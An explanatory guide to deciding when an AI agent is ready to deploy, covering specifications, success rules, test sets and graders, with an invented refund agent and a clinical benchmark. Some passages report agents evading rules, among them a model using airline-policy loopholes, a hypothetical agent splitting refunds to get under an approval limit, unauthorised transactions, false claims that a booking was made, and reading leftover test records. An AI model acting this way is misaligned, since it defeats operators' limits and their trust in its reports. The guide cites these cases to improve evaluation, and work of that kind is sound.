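# Deciding when an AI agent is ready to deploy: graduation criteria and capability assessments

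## What is being decided when an agent leaves the sandbox

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, check the policy and send the customer money. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent in much the same way, as a system that receives information from an environment and acts on its own towards a specified goal, typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools.

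Developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act without affecting real systems or people. Someone eventually has to decide whether to connect it to real databases, payment systems and customers. Graduation criteria are the conditions, set in advance, that the agent must meet before it is connected or later given more authority.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

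Testing a single chatbot reply is fairly simple. The tester sends a prompt, reads the response and scores it. An agent, however, works in a loop, in which it acts, observes the result and chooses its next action. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that this loop can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. An early mistake can affect every later step. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's order at its second step may then apply the refund policy correctly but pay the wrong person.

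An agent also changes the state of other systems. It can do damage directly, for example by making a wrong payment, while a chatbot's bad answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. Testers therefore have to check the database the agent works on as well as the conversation, and restore that database before the next attempt.

An agent can also pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, even if nobody has changed anything, because language models produce their output partly by chance. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence, however impressive it looks.

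### The parts of a test

Most of the working vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task. The trajectory is the full record of a trial, including tool calls, intermediate results and the final output. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A grader is the program, model or person that scores the trial.

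Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent shows why trajectory and outcome need separate terms. The agent may tell the customer at the end that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. A grader that queries the database will fail this trial, but one that reads only the closing message will pass it.

The opposite error is also possible. A grader that looks only at the database will miss the failure when an agent refunds the right amount to the right person without checking who made the request. Huo and colleagues point out that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole trajectory rather than only the final result.

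The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and action loop. It is different from the test harness, which is the software that sets up each task, runs the tests, records the trials and collects the scores.

The harness is part of the system being tested, so a team that passes its agent in one harness and ships it in another has not tested the system it ships. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) tested several combinations of model and harness on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 53.45 in the Codex harness.

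### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests by chat. The agent can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, read the refund policy and issue refunds of up to $100 without approval. It must pass larger refunds to an employee. In the sandbox, it works on a copy of the order system filled with made-up customers, and its payment tool moves no money. (Anthropic's guide gives an example of a similar test, in which a support agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and send a confirmation.) The shop has to decide whether to let the agent deal with real customers.

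### Capability, reliability and readiness

Capability is what an agent can do under test. Reliability is how often and how consistently it does the job correctly on the cases it will meet. Readiness is whether the agent, with its oversight and controls, is fit for a particular use.

Suppose the refund agent handles 90 of 100 test requests correctly. It might fail the same ten requests every time, all involving gift cards, in which case the shop can route gift-card requests to its staff and let the agent do the rest. Or it might fail any request about one time in ten, with no pattern, in which case no routing rule will help. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this objection to relying on average accuracy, and add that an average counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted file.

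The researchers then measured how closely accuracy and reliability have improved together. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a simulated customer-service benchmark and a benchmark of general research and file-handling tasks, running every task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, while reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is limited because they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness might give different results. Still, the findings are a good reason not to infer reliability from a model's rising accuracy scores.

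Reliability also depends on the setting. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses an older engineering definition of reliability, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. A figure measured with polite, made-up customers in November may not hold for real customers in the week after Christmas.

Readiness depends partly on things outside the agent. The refund agent might be right 99 times in 100, while the shop has nobody reading the logs and no way to switch off the payment tool on a Saturday night. The agent is capable, and perhaps reliable, but the shop is not ready to use it. A weaker agent might be ready for a smaller role, in which it drafts each refund and an employee approves the payment. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on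 the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) defines readiness as whether an organisation can deploy the agent safely, lawfully and accountably within a defined scope. Bousetouane treats readiness as a property of the whole system, which includes the model, its instructions and data, the legal obligations that apply and the people in charge. He works for ProofAgent.ai, whose testing software implements the readiness index he proposes, so his evidence for the index needs independent checking, but his definition of readiness does not depend on it.

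### Two meanings of "capability assessment"

People use "capability assessment" for two different questions. The first is whether the agent can do the job. The agent has to reach a minimum score, and higher is better. The second is whether the agent, or the model inside it, could do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a weapon. A score above the assessor's limit on this second question triggers extra safeguards or stops the release.

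The difference affects how the assessor should run the test. In a test of the job, the right harness is the one the shop will use, and a poor score in it counts against the agent even if the model could do better in another. In a test for serious harm, a poor score may only mean that the assessor did not try hard enough. Lu and colleagues found one research task on which GPT-5.2 scored 0.4 in Codex and zero in Claude Code, apparently because Codex encouraged it to keep searching. An assessor who had used only Claude Code would have wrongly reported that the model could not do the task, a mistake that is harmless for a research task but serious if the task is an attack on a network.

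An agent can cause harm without unusual ability. A refund agent needs only arithmetic to split a $240 refund into three payments that each stay under its $100 limit. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The shop has to check for this kind of overreach even if the model's maker has already tested for dangerous capability.

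### Who makes the decision

Up to three organisations make separate decisions before an agent is deployed. The laboratory decides whether to release the model. A company that builds an agent on the model decides which tools, instructions and harness to give it, and whether the product is fit to offer. The organisation that uses the agent decides whether to let it work with the organisation's own customers, data and money. One firm may make two or all three of these decisions.

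The laboratory's approval cannot replace the later decisions, because the laboratory has never seen the shop's refund policy. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent, which introduces new security, compliance and functional risks into the bank's other processes. The bank is best placed to look for these risks.

The builder and the shop also depend on a model they do not control. In the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 17 teams used closed models from outside suppliers, and 14 used models without further training. A newer model can break an agent built around the old one, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. When the laboratory updates its model, the builder and the shop have a new deployment decision to make.

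Someone in each organisation has to be responsible for deciding whether an agent is ready. The October 2026 practices, as National Law Review summarises them, call for a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, which should start only when leadership is satisfied. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. For the refund agent, the sensible reading is that someone other than the engineers who built it should also have to approve it.

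### How many teams test before release

Many teams deploy agents with little formal testing. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, the largest of three recent surveys, collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. Customer service, the refund agent's job, was the most common main use, at 26.5%. Of the respondents, 52.4% reported running offline evaluations, which test an agent on a prepared set of cases, and 37.3% reported online evaluations, which score its live work, while 29.5% ran neither. Even among respondents who already had agents in production, 22.8% ran neither.

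Far more respondents had some way to observe what their agents did (89%) than tested them. These figures may not apply to banks or hospitals, because LangChain sells software for building and testing agents, 63% of its respondents worked in technology, and about half worked in firms of fewer than 100 people. Running a test set is also less demanding than having graduation criteria, since a team can run one every night and still rely on intuition to decide when to release.

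Between December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues asked more directly about criteria in a much smaller survey of 27 AI product companies affiliated with a startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied only on a small set of sample cases that they inspected by hand, and only three had structured test sets with automated scoring. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

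Data that Pan and colleagues collected between April and November 2025 help explain how agents reach users in these conditions. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no curated set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. Only 31 respondents to their survey answered the question on evaluation methods, and 74% of those had people checking the agent's work. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Several interviewed teams also gave the agent read-only access or checked its changes in a sandbox first.

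A team without a test set may be relying on close supervision instead, which is reasonable while the supervision lasts. But when the team wants to relax it, it has little evidence that the agent can work alone. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and all three surveys predate most of 2026.

Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard exists for how much agent testing is enough, and that practitioners rely instead on project-by-project judgments about unusual cases, samples of trajectories and tolerable failure rates. In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) was studying gaps to produce voluntary guidelines, which would inform standards that industry writes. The October practices are also voluntary, and cover preventing and handling incidents rather than a pass mark for release.

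Safety standards are much more developed in aviation than for AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For agents, they suggest an organisation could set its own minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. For now, organisations have to write their own criteria and be able to defend them.

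### The steps of the decision

For the refund agent, the work runs in this order:

1. Define the job: which requests the agent handles, which it must pass on, and what counts as handling one well (the success rule).
2. Build the test requests and the graders, and keep some cases aside that nobody uses to tune the agent.
3. Repeat the trials to measure how reliably the agent does the job.
4. Decide which measurements to combine into one score, and which failures, such as paying a stranger, stop the release whatever the score.
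5. Set the pass mark before the final test run, along with the share of refunds that employees will review.
6. Check for dangerous capability and for acting beyond instructions, as with the split refund.
7. Judge whether the sandbox result will hold for real customers, who write unclear messages and sometimes lie.
8. Release the agent in stages, and test it again when the model, the tools or the refund policy changes.
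9. Record the evidence, and have a named person sign off on the release.

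## Defining the job and what counts as doing it well

The shop cannot test whether its agent handles refunds well until somebody defines "well" in a specification. This document describes the work the agent will do, the cases it will meet, its tools and permissions, what the testers will measure, and the success rule, which turns those measurements into a pass or fail for each trial.

Writing it early also reveals disagreements. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same brief and form different ideas of how the agent should handle unusual cases.

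### The parts of a specification

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the material into three documents. (Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.) A workflow specification covers the work, the cases and the tools. An evaluation specification covers the measurements and the success rule. A deployment specification covers the reliability the organisation requires, the human review it will provide and the costs it will accept. Because the documents are separate, two organisations can use the same test results but require different levels of reliability.

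The workflow should be narrow enough for one set of rules to cover it. "Customer service" is too broad, while "refund requests by chat for orders placed on our website" is about right.

The population of cases is all the cases the agent will encounter in use, in the proportions they will occur. For the shop, that includes customers who are owed nothing and customers who have forgotten their order number. A test set is a sample from this population, and a score on it predicts live performance only if the sample resembles the population.

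Permissions need exact wording. "Up to $100 without approval" could mean $100 per payment, per order or per customer per day. Splitting the $240 refund into payments of $100 or less would obey the first limit but break the other two.

Chatrath and colleagues also separate what the testers measure from what counts as success. In their notation, an evaluator g converts a trajectory Z into a list of measurements, q = g(Z). The success rule φ converts that list into one result, u = φ(q), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent's reliability is the average of u over the whole population. A team can therefore record a dozen things about each trial, such as its cost and tone, without making the result depend on all of them.

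### A clinical example

The example in *READY or Not* comes from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark by an overlapping team. Its team worked with clinicians to write 25 audit questions and applied each to 30 anonymised hospital records, for a total of 750 cases. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, consults the relevant guideline and returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous.

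The kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, so a rising level suggests kidney injury. The agent first has to establish the patient's creatinine baseline. It takes the lowest reading from three to twelve months before admission or, if there is none, the reading at admission. If that is missing too and the record documents chronic kidney disease, the agent uses a standard estimate.

"Yes" requires at least one reading within 48 hours after the scan to be at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. "No" requires at least two readings in that period, all below both thresholds, because a single normal reading could miss the peak.

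Suppose a patient's baseline is 1.0. If the later readings are 1.1 and 1.35, the answer is yes. If the only later reading is 1.1, the answer is indeterminate for lack of data. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the case is medically ambiguous whatever the readings are, because they do not reflect the patient's own kidney function.

"Indeterminate" is therefore sometimes the only correct answer. An agent that answers "no" from a single reading might be right about the patient, but the record does not support that answer. *READY or Not* counts a correct "indeterminate" as a success and treats it separately from the decision to send a finished audit to a clinician for review.

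Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, each a model with its harness, and found that all of them gave definite answers too readily. When the correct verdict was indeterminate, the systems gave a definite answer in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. They made the opposite error, declining to answer when the record settled the question, in only 7.3% to 16.5% of cases. A test could not have detected this pattern if it offered only "yes" and "no", with no option for an indeterminate verdict.

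The clinicians also listed required steps and prohibited shortcuts for each question. Prohibited shortcuts include relying on an administrative code alone and treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. If a doctor orders a CT scan at 9 a.m. and the hospital performs it at 6 p.m., an agent that uses the order time examines the wrong 48-hour window, though it may still reach the right verdict by luck.

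*READY or Not* gives a success rule that excludes such luck. A trial counts as a success (u = 1) only if the verdict is correct and the process has no disqualifying defect. When Chatrath and colleagues applied this rule to the full benchmark, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. GPT-5.5 dropped from 76.1% to 71.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 72.7% to 57.9%. A language model graded the process, so the size of the drop depends partly on that grader. The paper's main results use the verdict alone, with the stricter rule as a check, so the choice between the two rules remains open.

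The stricter rule can still pass a system that skips the required steps, as a case from another audit question shows. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, and nobody had tested the fluid for infection, so the correct verdict was indeterminate for lack of data. Three of the 16 systems gave that verdict. The grader credited none of the three with any of the five required steps but found no prohibited shortcuts, so the rule would pass them all. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to flag that an important test was missing, but it still answered "no", incorrectly. A success rule meant to ensure a proper investigation has to require the essential steps as well as forbid the shortcuts.

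The benchmark also shows why the population of cases matters. The right answer is indeterminate in 20% of its cases. *READY or Not* describes this mix as the natural distribution, but the benchmark's designers selected cases to include enough difficult ones and warn against reading the mix as clinical prevalence. The scores can be used to compare systems on these cases, but they do not estimate how often a system would be right in a hospital.

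A narrower job can also change which system looks best. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked twelfth of 16 overall, but came first on the kidney question with 93%. That question had 30 cases, so its lead over two systems that scored 90% is a difference of one patient. Even so, a hospital that wants only kidney audits should not choose by the overall score.

### Why good specifications are hard to write

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes how the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, failed a task in τ2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tests. The model acted as an airline's service agent for a stressed customer who wanted to change a flight. The airline's policy did not allow changes to the customer's basic economy ticket, and the expected answer was a refusal. But the policy let any passenger pay for a better cabin, and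 passengers in better cabins could change their flights, so the model proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight.

Anthropic's engineering guide calls this answer a better solution for the user, and its launch announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), calls it "insightful (and legitimate)". But the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, counts it as one of two loopholes, in passages reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The other was to cancel the booking and make a new one, on the reasoning that this was not a change. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent changes by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes.

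Both descriptions are defensible because the policy gave a rule without its purpose. An airline might welcome the upgrade if it wants to sell pricier tickets, but would call it evasion if it wants its cheapest bookings to stay fixed. The specification should state what each important rule is for. The shop's $100 limit exists so that an employee looks at every large refund, and if the specification says so, splitting the $240 refund is clearly a breach.

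Other requirements go unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. Anthropic's guide cites Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, as an example. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the test checks only one location, an agent could write a working script and still fail.

Ordinary language causes subtler trouble, because people can mean different things by the same words. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners wrote checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore anything written as a hashtag, while another was happy for it to turn "#Nike" into "Nike". The software gave both the same check, a search for the hashtag symbol, which did what only the second wanted.

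A specification also has to settle conflicts between aims. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent includes the identity check, an empathetic tone and a limit of ten turns. An agent can meet the turn limit by skipping questions it should ask, and an angry customer may need twelve turns. Customer satisfaction can also conflict with the policy, as it did at the airline. A customer the agent rightly refuses will probably give it a poor rating.

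Cost can also conflict with following the proper process. On the clinical benchmark, Claude Opus 5 reached the right verdict in 75.6% of cases at $2.05 per case, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 73.9% at $0.92. The gap was wider for following the proper process, where Opus 5 scored 82.0% and Sonnet 5 scored 70.8%. Whether Opus 5 is worth the extra $1.13 per case depends on whether the hospital needs only verdicts or also needs investigations it can defend to an auditor.

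Even two measures of care can rank the same system differently. Of the 16 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to give a definite answer when it should have held back, but it also had the lowest process score.

A team can handle these conflicts by deciding which aims are requirements and which to pursue only once those are met. According to Anthropic, Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, built its tests around three aims: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. In that order, they are reasonable priorities for many other agents.

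Finally, an indicator can stop tracking the goal once a team starts tuning the agent to improve that indicator, which economists call Goodhart's law. Anthropic warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided agents. If the tests include only questions that require a web search, the agent may end up searching every time. Similarly, if the shop measures only how many chats the agent closes without help, the easiest way to improve the figure is to refund everybody. The shop needs test cases where a refund is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

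Some indicators are poor measures of quality even before anyone tunes a system to score well on them. On the clinical benchmark, every system scored at least 0.985 out of 1 for citing records it had really retrieved, so that measure could not separate good systems from bad. Systems did differ in the share of their claims that the cited evidence supported, but those with a higher share were no more likely to reach correct verdicts. Such measures may still be worth recording, since an auditor needs accurate citations, but they cannot replace a measure of correctness.

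### Testing the two-expert rule

Anthropic's rule of thumb for judging a task is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. If they would not, the team should refine the task. The rule is easy to apply and catches a lot of vague wording.

Even a careful specification may leave experts disagreeing on a substantial minority of cases. In the clinical benchmark, two clinicians separately judged the same 25 cases and agreed on 80% of the verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Having four possible verdicts also left more room for disagreement than a simple pass or fail. But the clinicians applied detailed written criteria and read the same three model-written reports instead of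 searching the record themselves, which probably raised their agreement.

If a team removes every disputed case, its test becomes easier than the job. In one benchmark, three models set the reference verdicts by majority vote, and they disagreed on 194 of the 750 cases. When Chatrath and colleagues checked a sample with clinicians, the reference verdict matched the clinician's in all 46 cases where the models agreed, but in only 18 of the 24 where they split two to one. Dropping the split cases would remove about a quarter of the benchmark, including many of the hardest cases.

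Two experts can also agree and both miss something. In the τ2-bench task, two airline employees would probably have said that the basic economy passenger could not change the flight. The task would then have satisfied the two-expert rule, even though the policy allowed another way to change it.

The rule works least well for open-ended tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and that a market scan and a scientific report need different standards. A team can still look for agreement on narrower questions, such as whether the report contains certain key facts and whether its sources support its claims.

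When experts disagree about a case, finding out why is more useful than deleting it. If the experts read a rule differently, the team should rewrite the rule. If they lack information, the correct answer may be that nobody can tell. If they agree on the facts and the rule but still differ, whoever owns the job has to choose one answer, accept both, or tell the agent to hand such cases to a person.

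### Criteria drift, and when to stop revising

Even one person's standards can change during an hour of grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. In their study, nine practitioners marked a model's outputs as good or bad, using a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were.

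The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to start grading before they could discover what those criteria were. One of them twice gave an output a bad mark just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

The study was small. Each participant had at most 40 minutes, nearly all worked on the same short task, and most had no time for a second round. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the matter and compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes.

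A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), compared the criteria that people and language models wrote before and after seeing outputs. It too found that the outputs influenced the criteria. It also raised the question of whether these revisions are real improvements or merely fit the particular outputs that people saw.

Perhaps "every" was too strict in the proper-noun rule, or perhaps two people lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The shop also risks lowering its standard if it reads fifty chats in which the agent never confirms the refund amount and then decides that confirmation is optional. It could ask whether it would make the same change for a human employee.

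The practical answer is to revise the criteria during a pilot and then freeze them. In the clinical benchmark, two clinicians similarly reviewed every audit question and revised its thresholds, time limits and exclusions before any model produced reference verdicts. They also labelled each rule as coming from a guideline, established medical knowledge or choices made for the benchmark, so the team can tell later which rules it is free to change.

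A pilot needs a stopping point. *LLJ Cards* (2026) lists reporting questions for teams that use language models as graders, including whether the criteria changed after tuning and what the stopping criterion was. The shop might stop its pilot when 30 new chats in a row lead to no change in the written rules. It would then give the rules a version number, set the pilot chats aside and run the final test on chats that nobody has used.

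Even after freezing the criteria, the shop should correct a bad rule if the final test exposes one, and the earlier result then no longer counts. According to Chatrath and colleagues, a team that changes only its measurements or success rule can re-score saved trajectories, provided they contain everything the new rule requires. If the agent, its tools or the population changes, the team has to run the trials again. After changing a rule, the shop should also test the agent on some new cases, because the old ones prompted the change and the new rule may fit them too well.

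### A specification for the refund agent

The refund agent answers chat requests for refunds on orders from the shop's own website. It does not handle exchanges or warranty claims. The shop draws most of its test cases at random from a full year of past refund chats, including those from the weeks after Christmas and those with customers who were owed nothing. It adds examples of rare problems, such as suspected fraud, and reports them separately so that they do not distort the main score.

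The agent may read orders, delivery records and the refund policy. It may refund up to $100 in total per order, to the original payment method, but may not edit customer accounts. The shop then chooses indicators and decides which will count towards success.

| Indicator | How the shop measures it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | Compare the agent's choice to pay, refuse or hand over with the reference answer | Success rule |
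| Correct payment | Check the amount, order and recipient in the payment records | Success rule |
| Identity check | Confirm that it came before any payment | Success rule |
| Accurate closing message | Compare the message with the payment records | Success rule |
| Missed hand-overs | Count the cases needing a person that the agent decided itself | Success rule, and tracked as a rate |
| Needless hand-overs | Count the cases the agent could have decided but passed on | Success rule, and tracked as a rate |
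| Customer rating | Ask customers after the chat | Tracked only |
| Speed and cost | Record minutes, messages and model fees | Tracked only |

A trial passes only if all of the following are true:

1. The agent pays, refuses or hands over, whichever the reference answer requires.
2. It reads the order record and the current policy before it decides.
3. It confirms the customer's identity before it reveals order details or pays.
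4. Any payment is for the right amount, goes to the right customer, happens only once and keeps the order's total within $100.
5. Its closing message matches what it did.
6. It does not split a refund to avoid the limit, invent a policy or claim an approval that nobody gave.

Under this rule, an agent fails the trial if it sends $60 to the right customer without verifying the customer's identity, but passes if it politely refuses a customer whose return period ended last month, even if that customer leaves a one-star rating.

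The agent must hand the case to an employee when:

- the refund due on the order, including earlier payments, is more than $100
- it cannot confirm the customer's identity
- information is missing or the records conflict, for example when the courier recorded a delivery that the customer denies receiving
- the policy does not cover the case or supports two answers, as it might when someone returns a gift that another person bought
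- the customer asks for an exception because of illness or hardship
- a series of permitted steps would produce a result that the policy appears to forbid
- the customer reports an injury, threatens legal action or asks for a person.

The cases with missing information and the cases with unclear policy correspond to the two kinds of "indeterminate" in the clinical audit. A correct hand-over counts as a success, as a correct "indeterminate" does in the audit. These hand-overs are part of the agent's job and are separate from any checks employees make on refunds it has completed. The agent cannot pass by handing over every chat, because each needless hand-over is a failed trial.

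## Building the tests and grading the work

The shop now has written rules for a good refund. It also needs test cases for the agent and graders that apply the rules correctly. Mistakes in either can lead the shop to reject a good agent or deploy a bad one.

### Choosing the test cases

The shop's test set should contain:

- ordinary requests, such as a late parcel or a jumper in the wrong size
- rare or ambiguous requests, such as a gift that somebody other than the buyer returns
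- requests the agent should refuse or hand over, such as a $180 refund or a return that arrives a month late
- past failures, including mistakes by employees and by earlier versions of the agent.

The shop's random sample of past chats will include some refusals and oddities, but perhaps too few to reveal a weakness, so the shop adds more.

Anthropic recommends that a team starting from nothing use 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which the team can find in its bug reports and support queue. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a small set is enough to detect them. A release decision needs a larger set that also includes tasks other than past failures, because the rate at which new requests will go wrong can't be estimated from past failures alone.

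Teams often forget to test what happens when the surrounding software breaks. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. For the refund agent, an obvious case to test is a payment system that sends the money but times out before confirming the payment, because an agent that simply tries again will pay the customer twice.

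The shop cannot just replay a past chat, because the agent will ask questions that the employee didn't. The usual solution is to have a second language model play the customer. The shop gives this model the customer's goal and the facts the customer knows, and loads the matching order records into the sandbox. It also has to set the sandbox's clock to the date of the chat, or the return period will have expired in every case.

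Employees should write the reference answer by applying the current policy, since whoever handled the original chat may have got it wrong. The shop also has to choose its held-out cases before anyone starts tuning the agent. If ten customers complained about the same batch of faulty kettles, all ten chats should go into either the tuning set or the held-out set, because the tenth chat is hardly a new case for an agent tuned on the other nine.

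### Reference solutions and clean environments

A reference solution is a known way to complete a task that passes all of its graders. For a $60 refund, it could be a short script that confirms the customer's identity, reads the order and the policy, pays $60 and sends an accurate message. If the script fails, the shop learns that the task or a grader is faulty before it attributes failures to the agent. It's also worth writing scripts that pay the wrong customer or skip the identity check, for example, to confirm that they fail.

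If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic advises first suspecting a fault in the task. In one subtle example it gives, tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instruction failed, doing worse than models that ignored it.

The sandbox's tools can also be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a car-rental tool in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents. When an agent makes a reservation, the tool repeats the end time in its success message but never stores it, so a grader that looks only at the stored reservation cannot check whether the agent requested the right end time. After running each reference solution, the shop should compare the order database with what the tools reported.

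If the shop doesn't reset the database between trials, an order refunded in one trial will still be refunded in the next, which changes the right answer. Leftover data can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as it did in some of Anthropic's internal tests, where Claude read the records that earlier trials had left in the project's version history. If several trials fail because the server ran out of memory, the failures are together one piece of evidence about the server.

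The test environment should also stay the same from month to month. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. The faults lowered one leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. A company that ran this test a few months apart could have wrongly concluded that its agent was getting worse.

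### Tests for improvement and tests for regression

Improvement tests contain tasks that the agent still struggles with, so its score starts low and has room to rise. Regression tests check that the agent can still do what it did before, so its score on them should stay close to 100%. Once the agent reliably passes an improvement test, the team can move that test into the regression set. The team should also add a regression test for each past failure after fixing it.

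Tests can't measure an agent's improvement if it already passes nearly all of them or if they cover the wrong kind of work. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests were coding tasks to complete in one go, and they missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work.

The release decision should rest mainly on the held-out random sample, rather than on the hard cases or the regression set. An agent might score 40% on a set of deliberately hard cases while handling 97% of live requests correctly, and it might score 100% on a regression set because its developers spent weeks fixing those cases. A regression failure is still a reason to stop and investigate, particularly if it involves a payment.

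### Code, models and people as graders

Each kind of grader suits different parts of the refund agent's work.

| Grader | Good at detecting | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Wrong amounts, wrong recipients, double payments, a missing identity check | Misleading or rude messages, and correct answers in an unexpected form | Engineering time at first, then almost nothing per trial |
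| Language model | Invented policies, unclear explanations, poor tone | Plausible mistakes, especially in arithmetic, and its verdict may vary between runs | A fee per trial, plus people's time to validate it |
| Person | Subtle problems, including faults in the test itself | Details, when tired or rushed, and people also disagree with one another | The slowest and most expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with models where necessary, and with people mainly to check the other two. Code is the right choice for anything in the payment records, but it can be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. One grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some task descriptions were ambiguous. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and ran the model in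 a less restrictive harness.

Teams can also make code checks too strict by requiring the agent to call its tools in one exact order. Anthropic advises against this because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. The shop's success rule does require an identity check before any payment. The grader can enforce that and still let the agent read the order record and the policy in either order.

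Huo and colleagues suggest borrowing a related method from software testing, which checks whether results relate to each other as they should instead of comparing each one with a fixed answer. The shop could run the same request twice, once from a polite customer and once from an angry one, and check that the decision is the same.

The shop needs a model or a person to grade the closing message. Anthropic advises giving model graders clear criteria, grading each aspect with a separate call, and allowing the answer "Unknown". The shop could use one call to check whether the refund stated in the message matches the payment record, and another to check whether the message includes any made-up policy. An employee would then review the "Unknown" answers.

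A model grader can make simple mistakes. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues found that the model grader accepted an answer of 45 minutes plus 8 minutes, or 53 minutes in total. The shop should use code to check arithmetic.

### Checking a model grader against people

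Before relying on a model grader, the shop should compare its verdicts with those of people who haven't seen them. Suppose two employees grade 200 trials independently and settle their differences. They pass 180 trials and fail 20. The model then grades the same 200, with these invented results:

| | Employees pass | Employees fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model passes | 176 | 12 | 188 |
| Model fails | 4 | 8 | 12 |
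| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The model agrees with the employees on 184 of 200 trials, or 92%, but it misses 12 of the 20 failures. Because most trials are good, a grader can agree with people most of the time and still be nearly useless for finding bad ones. Here, a grader that passed everything without reading it would agree on 90%.

Cohen's kappa makes the problem easier to see. Given how often each side passes a trial, they would agree on 85.2% of trials by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.46. For a release decision, though, the two error rates are the most useful figures. The model fails 2% of good trials and passes 60% of bad ones.

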